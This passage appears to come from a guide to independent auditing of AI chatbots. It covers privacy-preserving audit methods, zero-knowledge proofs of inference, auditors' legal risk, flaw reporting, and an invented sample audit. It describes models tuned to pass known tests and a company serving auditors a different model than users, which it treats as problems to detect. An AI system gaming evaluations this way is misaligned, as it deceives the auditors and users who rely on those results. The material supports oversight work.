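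Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Oversight Board, reports in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. The requests asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or tried to change what models produce. None of the agencies supplied the information. Many replied that they held none or had no relevant policy, which may be true. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding some of the information, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and refused again on appeal. The requests did not cover any of the five restrictive places in the study, so even full answers would not have explained the higher refusal rate.

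The companies know what governments have asked them to do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the number of government requests for users' data and how many they complied with. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. Asare-Kyei found almost no information about the substance of governments' dealings with either company. If companies published each request to change a model's answers, with its date and their response, an auditor could check whether the model refused more often afterwards. The auditor would also need the company's training records to rule out training data as the cause.

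## Protecting private conversations and trade secrets

AI companies keep training records and users' chats from auditors mainly because competitors could profit from what the auditors learn and because the chats are private. Both reasons justify limiting access, but neither justifies refusing every request. Several techniques let an auditor check a claim without seeing the confidential information behind it.

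### The trade-secret argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A model's weights, design and training methods are valuable because competitors don't have them.
2. An auditor with access would learn things that could help a competitor copy the model.
3. Contracts cannot reliably stop that knowledge from spreading.

If all three hold, a company should give auditors no more than it gives customers.

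The first premise is plainly true of weights and training methods. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. They also describe less respectable reasons for secrecy. A company that hides its training data is harder to sue over copyright, and a company that hides which version it is running could show auditors one model and sell users another. They present these as incentives, not as things companies have done.

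There is direct evidence for the second premise, that even a model's outputs can reveal part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. However, nobody has extended the attack to deeper layers, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to a limit on what outputs reveal rather than to a missing technique.

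The attack is a poor reason to turn auditors away, because it needed only ordinary API access. The same is true of distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another chatbot's answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that AI companies accused rivals of distillation campaigns in 2026. An auditor who has signed a contract is easier to sue than an anonymous customer, and Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly cover the extra risk of showing evaluators word probabilities.

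The third premise has some force, since evaluators change jobs and attackers can hack them. But the damage from a leak depends on what the auditor holds. Weights or a training recipe would be worth a great deal to a competitor, whereas the share of replies that flattered users before and after an update would reveal almost nothing about how to build ChatGPT. The argument supports keeping weights on the company's own computers, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold test results, counts of complaints or the dates of changes.

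### The privacy argument

This argument also has three premises:

1. Chats contain intimate facts about users and the people they know.
2. Users don't expect outsiders to read them.
3. Removing names does not reliably make a conversation anonymous.

On this view, a company that let auditors read chats would betray its users. The first and third premises are sound. The second is probably right about what users expect, but companies already let outsiders read chats.

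*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations. A contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises several possible replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's memories, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI filters personal details out of the chats, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses human reviewers, for users who have opted in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

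Chats also leak by accident. In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues recorded what 42 chatbot websites sent to trackers, the scripts that advertising and analytics companies supply to websites (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2027). Twenty-one sites sent the title of the conversation and nine sent the user's exact words. Trackers routinely collect page titles, and on a chatbot site the title often sums up what the user asked. In the researchers' tests, health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety, and legal chatbots questions about immigration status.

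Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots tested, 13 leaked conversation titles or prompts, and eight of these sent both the conversation and the user's email address to the same company. ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. ChatGPT and Grok removed their trackers before a later stage of the study. The study found no such leaks from Claude, Gemini or Copilot, but it did not count data that a site sent to its own company's domains.

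An accidental leak doesn't justify a deliberate disclosure, and people whose chats have leaked are still entitled to privacy. OpenAI's use of contractors is stronger evidence against the privacy argument than the leaks are. OpenAI lets outsiders read chats when it considers the work worthwhile, and rating replies for sycophancy is close to what an auditor would do, so it can't consistently claim that no outsider may read a chat under any conditions. It can reasonably hold auditors to stricter conditions than contractors, because auditors publish their findings.

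In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company must tell people, when it collects their data, who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. A company that hid usernames from auditors would therefore still have to tell users about the auditors. A company that intends to allow audits should mention them in its privacy notice now, because chats collected before then may be harder to share.

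### Secure rooms and remote queries

In a secure room, an auditor works on a computer that holds the data but cannot send it out, and somebody checks the results before the auditor takes them away. With remote queries, the auditor writes a program, the company runs it on the data, and the auditor receives only the output. An auditor could use either method to study a model's internals or users' chats without keeping a copy.

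These arrangements control what information is released, but the auditor still has to trust the company to supply complete data, which Facebook failed to do for Social Science One, and to run the program as written. Whoever checks the results must also be willing to release embarrassing ones.

Even totals can reveal what one person discussed. Suppose an auditor learns that 1,500 users in a city discussed suicide, and that the number is 1,499 if one 43-year-old teacher is left out. The difference shows that the teacher discussed suicide. A reviewer could refuse the second query, but might not notice the same subtraction spread across dozens of queries that each look harmless.

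### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. For any possible result, it guarantees that:

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

The same limit applies if the data with your chats and the data without them are swapped. A smaller privacy parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including your chats makes any published result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely.

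For a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a sharp peak. Its standard deviation is:

√2 × k / ε

Here k is the most that one user can change the count. If each user contributes one conversation, k is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 and stays within 30 of zero 95 per cent of the time. A true count of 1,500 would usually be published as a figure between 1,470 and 1,530, an error of no more than 2 per cent. A true count of 12 would usually be published as a figure between −18 and 42, and the published figure would be negative about 15 per cent of the time.

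The noise grows in proportion to the number of conversations one user may contribute:

| Most conversations per user | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 1,500 cases | As a share of 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.9% | 118% |
| 10 | 141 | 9.4% | 1,180% |
| 100 | 1,414 | 94% | 11,800% |

The simplest remedy is to count users instead of conversations, since nobody can then change the total by more than one. A company could also cap each user's contribution at, say, three conversations, which gives a standard deviation of 42. But the cap would discard the most data from people who have the most conversations about distress, who may be the ones an auditor most wants to study.

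A company could keep the noise at 14 by protecting each conversation separately, but this weakens the guarantee for heavy users. Someone with 100 conversations would effectively have an ε of 10, which is hardly any protection because e^10 is about 22,000. An auditor who reads that a figure is "differentially private" should therefore ask what ε is and whether it covers a conversation or a person.

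Repeated counts also reduce the protection. If an auditor wants 20 weekly counts of users and the total ε must stay at 0.1, each count gets an ε of 0.005. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to 283, which is 19 per cent of a weekly count of 1,500 and enough to hide most changes after an update.

ChatGPT has so many users that even rare behaviour often produces large counts. Counts become small when an auditor divides the data finely, for example by counting wrong answers about postal voting in Wyoming in one week. The noise that differential privacy adds distorts small counts proportionally more, so the method suits broad trends better than local problems. Someone still has to read individual conversations to judge whether a reply was harmful. Users must trust the company to add the noise, and auditors must trust that the original count is accurate, because noise doesn't correct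 for missing users or a faulty classifier.

### Attested hardware

Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation for system prompts, and the same method can cover a whole audit. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test into a sealed part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, where neither can read what the other has loaded. The processor signs a fingerprint of the model and the testing software, runs the test and releases only the score.

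Outsiders can then verify that a specific model got that score on a specific test and that nobody altered the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this design for AI safety tests and acknowledges that it still depends on the hardware's makers. Researchers have broken into such environments before. Someone both sides trust also has to read the testing software, because a valid signature doesn't show that the test was well written.

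An attested score applies only to the model inside the sealed environment. The company's public servers would have to produce matching signatures to show that users get the same model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on a related system, in which only servers verified as trustworthy can read users' data. The system's stated purpose is to protect the data and the model's weights, but auditors could use similar signatures to check which software a server is running.

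### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it. For a chatbot, it works like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that hides the model's weights but that the company cannot later match to different weights.
2. The auditor sends a prompt.
3. The company returns the model's answer with a proof.
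4. The auditor's software checks the proof against the fingerprint, without seeing the weights.

The auditor needs no trust in the hardware, only in the underlying cryptography and the checking software.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended the idea to training. With their system, ZkAudit, a company first proves that it trained a hidden model on a hidden dataset. It can then prove the answer to a question about either one. It cost $10.59 to check whether a film recommender had ranked an item unfairly low, and $108 to check 1,020 training images for copyright violations. The most expensive audit, which trained a recommender twice to measure the effect of a change, cost $8,456.

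In principle, OpenAI could use such a proof to show how much weight the thumbs-up score had in training GPT-4o. But ZkAudit's experiments covered only image classifiers and small recommenders, and proving how a large language model was trained would take far more computation. ZkAudit also reveals the model's design, and it cannot detect whether someone tampered with the data before training.

Proving a single answer is far easier, and the computation required fell sharply in 2026. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Then, in *Progress on provable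 inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic presented FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg described another system in *Sable* (2026) the same month.

| System | Model tested | Cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | Yes |
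| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the normal computing time; 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | No |

The computing time is manageable for an audit. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens a second on one processor, after a one-off setup of 39 minutes. If each of the 1,030 questions in a voting audit fitted into one 1,024-token request, the company would need about 2.7 hours to produce the proofs, and the auditor would need about five hours to check them on an ordinary computer.

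Proving every answer for every user would be far too expensive, but the company might only need to prove the answers that an auditor picks afterwards. If it were secretly sending 16 per cent of requests to another model, 30 random checks would have a 99.5 per cent chance of catching at least one.

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and that a reply cut short still passes. A message to someone in distress could lose a final sentence containing the helpline number without the auditor noticing. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops and the random choice of words, but they would gradually leak a private model's weights.

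Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations. In FlashProve's version, the most likely token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. Unless the company serves this version to the public, the auditor is testing a slightly different model. The proof covers only the model's own computation, so a search tool or filter could still change what the user sees. FlashProve's developers don't promise that their paper, their formally verified protocol and the software that runs all match, so a person has to check that they do.

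*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, checks on a sample of computations where traffic is heavy, and trusted hardware where both sides accept the chip's maker. For chatbots, that probably means proofs for a few disputed answers and spot checks on everyday traffic, or hardware signatures if the auditor trusts the chip.

### Protecting the auditor's test

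Most of these techniques protect the company and its users. Bucknall and colleagues argue that auditors need protection too, because a company that sees a test can train its model on the questions. They call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other has reason to hide.

They compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and cut their pollution only during the test. An AI company might not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when an official evaluation is under way and controls the system throughout. It also has a legitimate reason to watch the evaluation, which is to confirm that the auditor follows the agreed rules and handles secrets safely.

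Some companies promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they won't keep the prompts, but auditors have no way to verify this. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, recounts that in November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several companies that host AI models, some of them affecting requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter then stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero retention.

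Techniques that protect the company's secrets can expose more of the audit to the company. One remote-query proposal that Bucknall and colleagues examined requires the company to read and approve all of the auditor's code, and they note that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues assume the company can see the whole audit. An early demonstration of sealed hardware hid the test from the company, but it could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the auditor. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets without new technology, if the company were willing to give up some control.

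Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping auditors' tests secret. One is that outsiders can't check secret tests, so a bad auditor could publish nonsense. They suggest that an independent body could accredit auditors, and that only sensitive tests need to stay secret. The other is that companies know their models best and could help auditors design better tests. After an early outside evaluation, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped more if it had known the evaluators' methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give auditors more information about the model, even if the auditors then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. That seems right for tests of flattery, because a company could easily train its model on the auditor's scenarios. Secrecy matters less for tests about voting deadlines, because a company that corrects its model's answers to the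 auditor's questions also helps voters.

An auditor can check whether a company has trained its chatbot on the test prompts without the company's help. Before the first test, the auditor splits the prompts at random into two halves and sends only one. After the next update, the auditor sends both. If the chatbot flatters users on 10 per cent of the old prompts and 20 per cent of the reserved ones, the company has probably trained on the test, deliberately or not. With 500 prompts in each half, that gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4. The auditor can use the reserved half only once, because sending it gives the company a copy.

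## Legal risk to auditors and the reporting of findings

An outside auditor who tests a chatbot through its website has usually accepted the company's terms of service, which are a contract, by opening an account. If a test breaks those terms, the company may close the account and, in rare cases, sue the auditor.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", as do its *Europe Terms of Use*. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or explicit permission. Google's ban is narrower. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, it covers automated access "in violation of the machine-readable instructions on our web pages", such as files that tell web crawlers which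 pages not to visit.

A script that is ordinary use through the API can therefore breach the terms on the website, which is the version voters see. A business subscription doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which also govern ChatGPT Enterprise, prohibit any method of extracting data "other than as permitted through the APIs".

| Way of testing | Terms it may break |
|---|---|
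| Ordinary questions through the API | Usually none |
| Ordinary questions typed by hand on the website | Usually none |
| A script that operates the website | OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on automation |
| Sock-puppet accounts with invented names | OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on accurate account details |
| Extra accounts to get past a message limit | OpenAI's ban on circumventing rate limits |
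| Prompts designed to defeat safety filters | All three companies' rules |

Anthropic also prohibits uses of Claude that the company reasonably believes expose it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover an accurate audit with embarrassing results. A court might reject that reading, but an auditor can't be sure in advance that it would.

### From a ban to a lawsuit

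The most likely penalty for an auditor is an account ban. OpenAI can suspend an account for breaking its terms or because the use could cause harm, and the user can appeal to its support team. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses software and human reviewers to detect misuse, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account. Someone who tests Gemini from an everyday account could therefore lose access to their email. A ban also ends the series of measurements in a drift test.

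*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge how many suspensions were unfair. The exception is the case of co-author Reid Southen, an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images.

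A company could also sue for breach of contract. OpenAI requires private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, but it can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use. Anthropic requires users to cover its costs from any breach "or alleged breach" of the terms. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, a category that could include a university. Before testing, researchers should find out whether their employer would pay for a legal defence.

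Two US statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits and criminal charges for accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that defeating a chatbot's filters does this. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected researchers' request for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that their difficulties came mainly from companies' terms and account controls, not from section 1201. That reasoning is somewhat reassuring for auditors, but it doesn't protect them from a lawsuit.

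### What US courts have decided

In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal trial court in Washington held that breaking a public website's terms was not by itself a crime under the CFAA. It then dismissed the case as moot, without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

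The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because liability depends on whether the "gates" to a part of the computer are up or down for the user, not on the user's purpose. A footnote left open whether contracts can limit authorised access or only technical barriers can.

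An auditor who types questions into an open account is on fairly safe ground under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The legal position is less certain for an auditor who runs a script that the terms of service forbid, and worse for one who returns after a ban. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court found a company liable under the CFAA because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. It is therefore safer for a banned auditor to appeal than to open another account.

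X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate dealt with contract claims. After the Center, a nonprofit, published reports about hate speech on X, the company accused it of breaching the terms of service by collecting posts automatically. X did not claim that the reports were false, but it sought millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of them. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the nonprofit for its speech.

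The ruling helps auditors whose findings cause a company to lose customers. But it did not establish that automated collection is allowed or that such terms are unenforceable, and a company that sued over the load on its servers would have a different case. The decision also came from a trial court, and X appealed. Even before the ruling, more than 100 researchers had said they stopped studying X for fear that Musk would sue, according to a November 2023 Ars Technica report that Longpre and colleagues cite.

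Facebook stopped a study without a lawsuit, so it never had to prove to a judge that the researchers had done anything wrong. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that they stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's advert archive. The company cited users' privacy and an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. An FTC official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research.

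### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two voluntary promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researchers, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

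Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also offer an independently reviewed access programme and a transparent appeals process, and could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. The technical safe harbour would have mattered more than the legal one to the NYU researchers, who lost their accounts but were not sued.

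Researchers would qualify based on their conduct, regardless of who employed them. They would have to test only the systems covered, report flaws promptly, avoid disrupting the service, and stop if they came across other people's data. They would also have to keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

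Longpre and colleagues say that protection would depend on a review of what the person did, so bad actors could not get it just by calling themselves researchers. Someone who used a chatbot to run a fraud would fail that review, and illegal acts would remain illegal. Brundage and colleagues agree that researchers should have to show that they met the conditions, and that nobody should get blanket immunity.

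This answers the objection to the legal promise better than the objection to the technical one, because a court can examine someone's conduct a year later, while a company has to decide immediately whether to block an account being used to request dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. They offer independently reviewed appeals as an alternative, since a company could still choose only friendly partners.

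The objection is much weaker for everyday behaviour, since a thousand answers about voter registration are of no use to a criminal. Limiting how many answers an auditor can collect could address a company's worry that a competitor might pose as an auditor to gather training data, because an audit needs far fewer answers than training does.

### Who offers protection in 2026

Most company programmes were designed for security bugs, such as a flaw that lets one user read another's chats. OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" in 2024 after reading a draft of the safe-harbour proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. The wording might cover a university study of chatbot flattery, but probably not one by a newspaper.

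Anthropic's disclosure policy covers tests that look for security vulnerabilities, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes. Anthropic asks researchers to give notice before revealing a vulnerability, but recognises their right to publish and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. Google's terms prohibit adversarial prompting (attempts to trick a model into misbehaving) outside Google's own testing programmes.

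HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms, and to support them if third parties bring claims. It covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't say which companies have adopted the safe harbour, so an auditor would need to check a company's HackerOne page.

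Governments have not filled this gap in legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A chatbot's wrong answers about voting, for example, are unlikely to count as a security matter. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, point out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but has not done the same for people who study AI safety. Brundage and colleagues note that companies could promise such protection without waiting for a law.

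### What to record

An auditor who claims a safe harbour has to show what they did, so careful records serve a legal purpose as well as a scientific one. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist covering who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, any conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. To complete it, auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

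Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Access and resources averaged 0.35, and integrity, which covers payment and conflicts of interest, averaged 0.15. None of the reports stated what would make its results out of date, which is a serious omission for a chatbot because it can change within days. The scores measure only how much each report disclosed, so a badly run test that was fully described could score well.

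### Notify, publish, retest

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) adapts the way security researchers report bugs. It proposes a standard flaw report, clear rules for researchers, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a way to send one report to everyone affected. Each flaw report gives the system and version, the date of the behaviour, enough detail to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. An auditor reporting flattery could cite the company's published rules for its model.

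Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned this idea into an online form after surveying 12 existing reporting systems. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model, version, access route and user's location, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. Of the four company channels the researchers compared, three accepted only reports of vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's form for reporting content accepted safety incidents.

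The FLARE-AI reporting form accepts any kind of flaw and has six required fields. The auditor can download the completed report or send it to several companies and incident databases at once. Reports involving child sexual abuse material follow a separate path, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Submitting a report through the form does not protect the auditor from a lawsuit.

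For an audit of everyday behaviour, the procedure could be:

1. Save every reply and repeat a sample of the questions to confirm the result.
2. Send the company the finding, prompts and replies, with a publication date.
3. Correct any errors the company finds, and print its response. Unlike some evaluators under contract, an independent auditor does not have to give the company a veto or a right to redact.
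4. Publish the report and data, without anyone's personal details.
5. Test again after the company announces a fix, and publish that result too.

Security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix a hole before they publish it, so that attackers don't learn about it first. Reporting that a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline carries no such danger, and delaying the report leaves voters misinformed. Two weeks' notice is reasonable when an election is near, or less if the registration deadline is only days away. A longer period makes sense if the report would show people how to get harmful advice out of the chatbot.

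### A sample report

Chatbot Q and its results are invented. The auditors wrote 16 questions about postal voting for each of the 50 states, chose eight per state at random for the first test, and kept the other eight in reserve.

| Item | What the report states | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Of 400 questions, Chatbot Q answered 72 wrongly (18%) and refused 24 (6%) | "72 wrong answers" could be out of 100 or 10,000 |
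| System and route | Free website, "Standard" mode; exact snapshot unknown | The company can object that users get a different version |
| Dates | 14–16 September 2026 | Nobody can tell whether a later update fixed the problem |
| Settings | Two new accounts in the auditors' names; memory off, search on; English, from a US address; each question typed by hand in a new chat | Earlier chats or location might explain the errors |
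| Prompts | Full list of 400, with the method of selection | The auditors might have picked only questions that failed |
| Grading | Answers from state election offices, recorded on 11 September; two people graded separately and agreed on 96% (kappa 0.90) | Nobody can check that the "wrong" answers were wrong |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 13–23% | Readers may think a rival's 15% is clearly better |
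| Limitations | The questions are not from real users, and the test does not show how many voters were misled | A headline may claim that 18% of voters got wrong answers |
| Auditors | Three university researchers; no money or credits from any AI company | Readers can't judge possible bias |
| Expiry | Any change to the model or search, or 3 November 2026 at the latest | People may quote the figure for years |
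| Notice | Sent on 17 September, published on 1 October; the company replied that it had corrected its sources | Readers don't know whether the company had a chance to respond |

The confidence interval allows for errors that cluster by state. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same state, the 400 answers give about as much information as 235 independent ones.

Readers need the prompts and answer key to check the 18 per cent error rate, the system and test dates to know which product it describes, and the total number of questions to interpret the 72 errors. Leaving out any of these would make the report worthless. It would be weaker without the agreement between graders or the auditors' funding, but others could still repeat the test.

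The auditors retested Chatbot Q on 5–7 October, using both sets of questions. It answered 6 per cent of the original questions and 14 per cent of the reserved ones wrongly. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the company had probably corrected only the answers it had been shown. The fall from the earlier 18 per cent on the original questions to 14 per cent on the reserved ones could easily be due to chance. If the auditors had repeated only the original questions, they would have reported that the error rate had fallen by two thirds.
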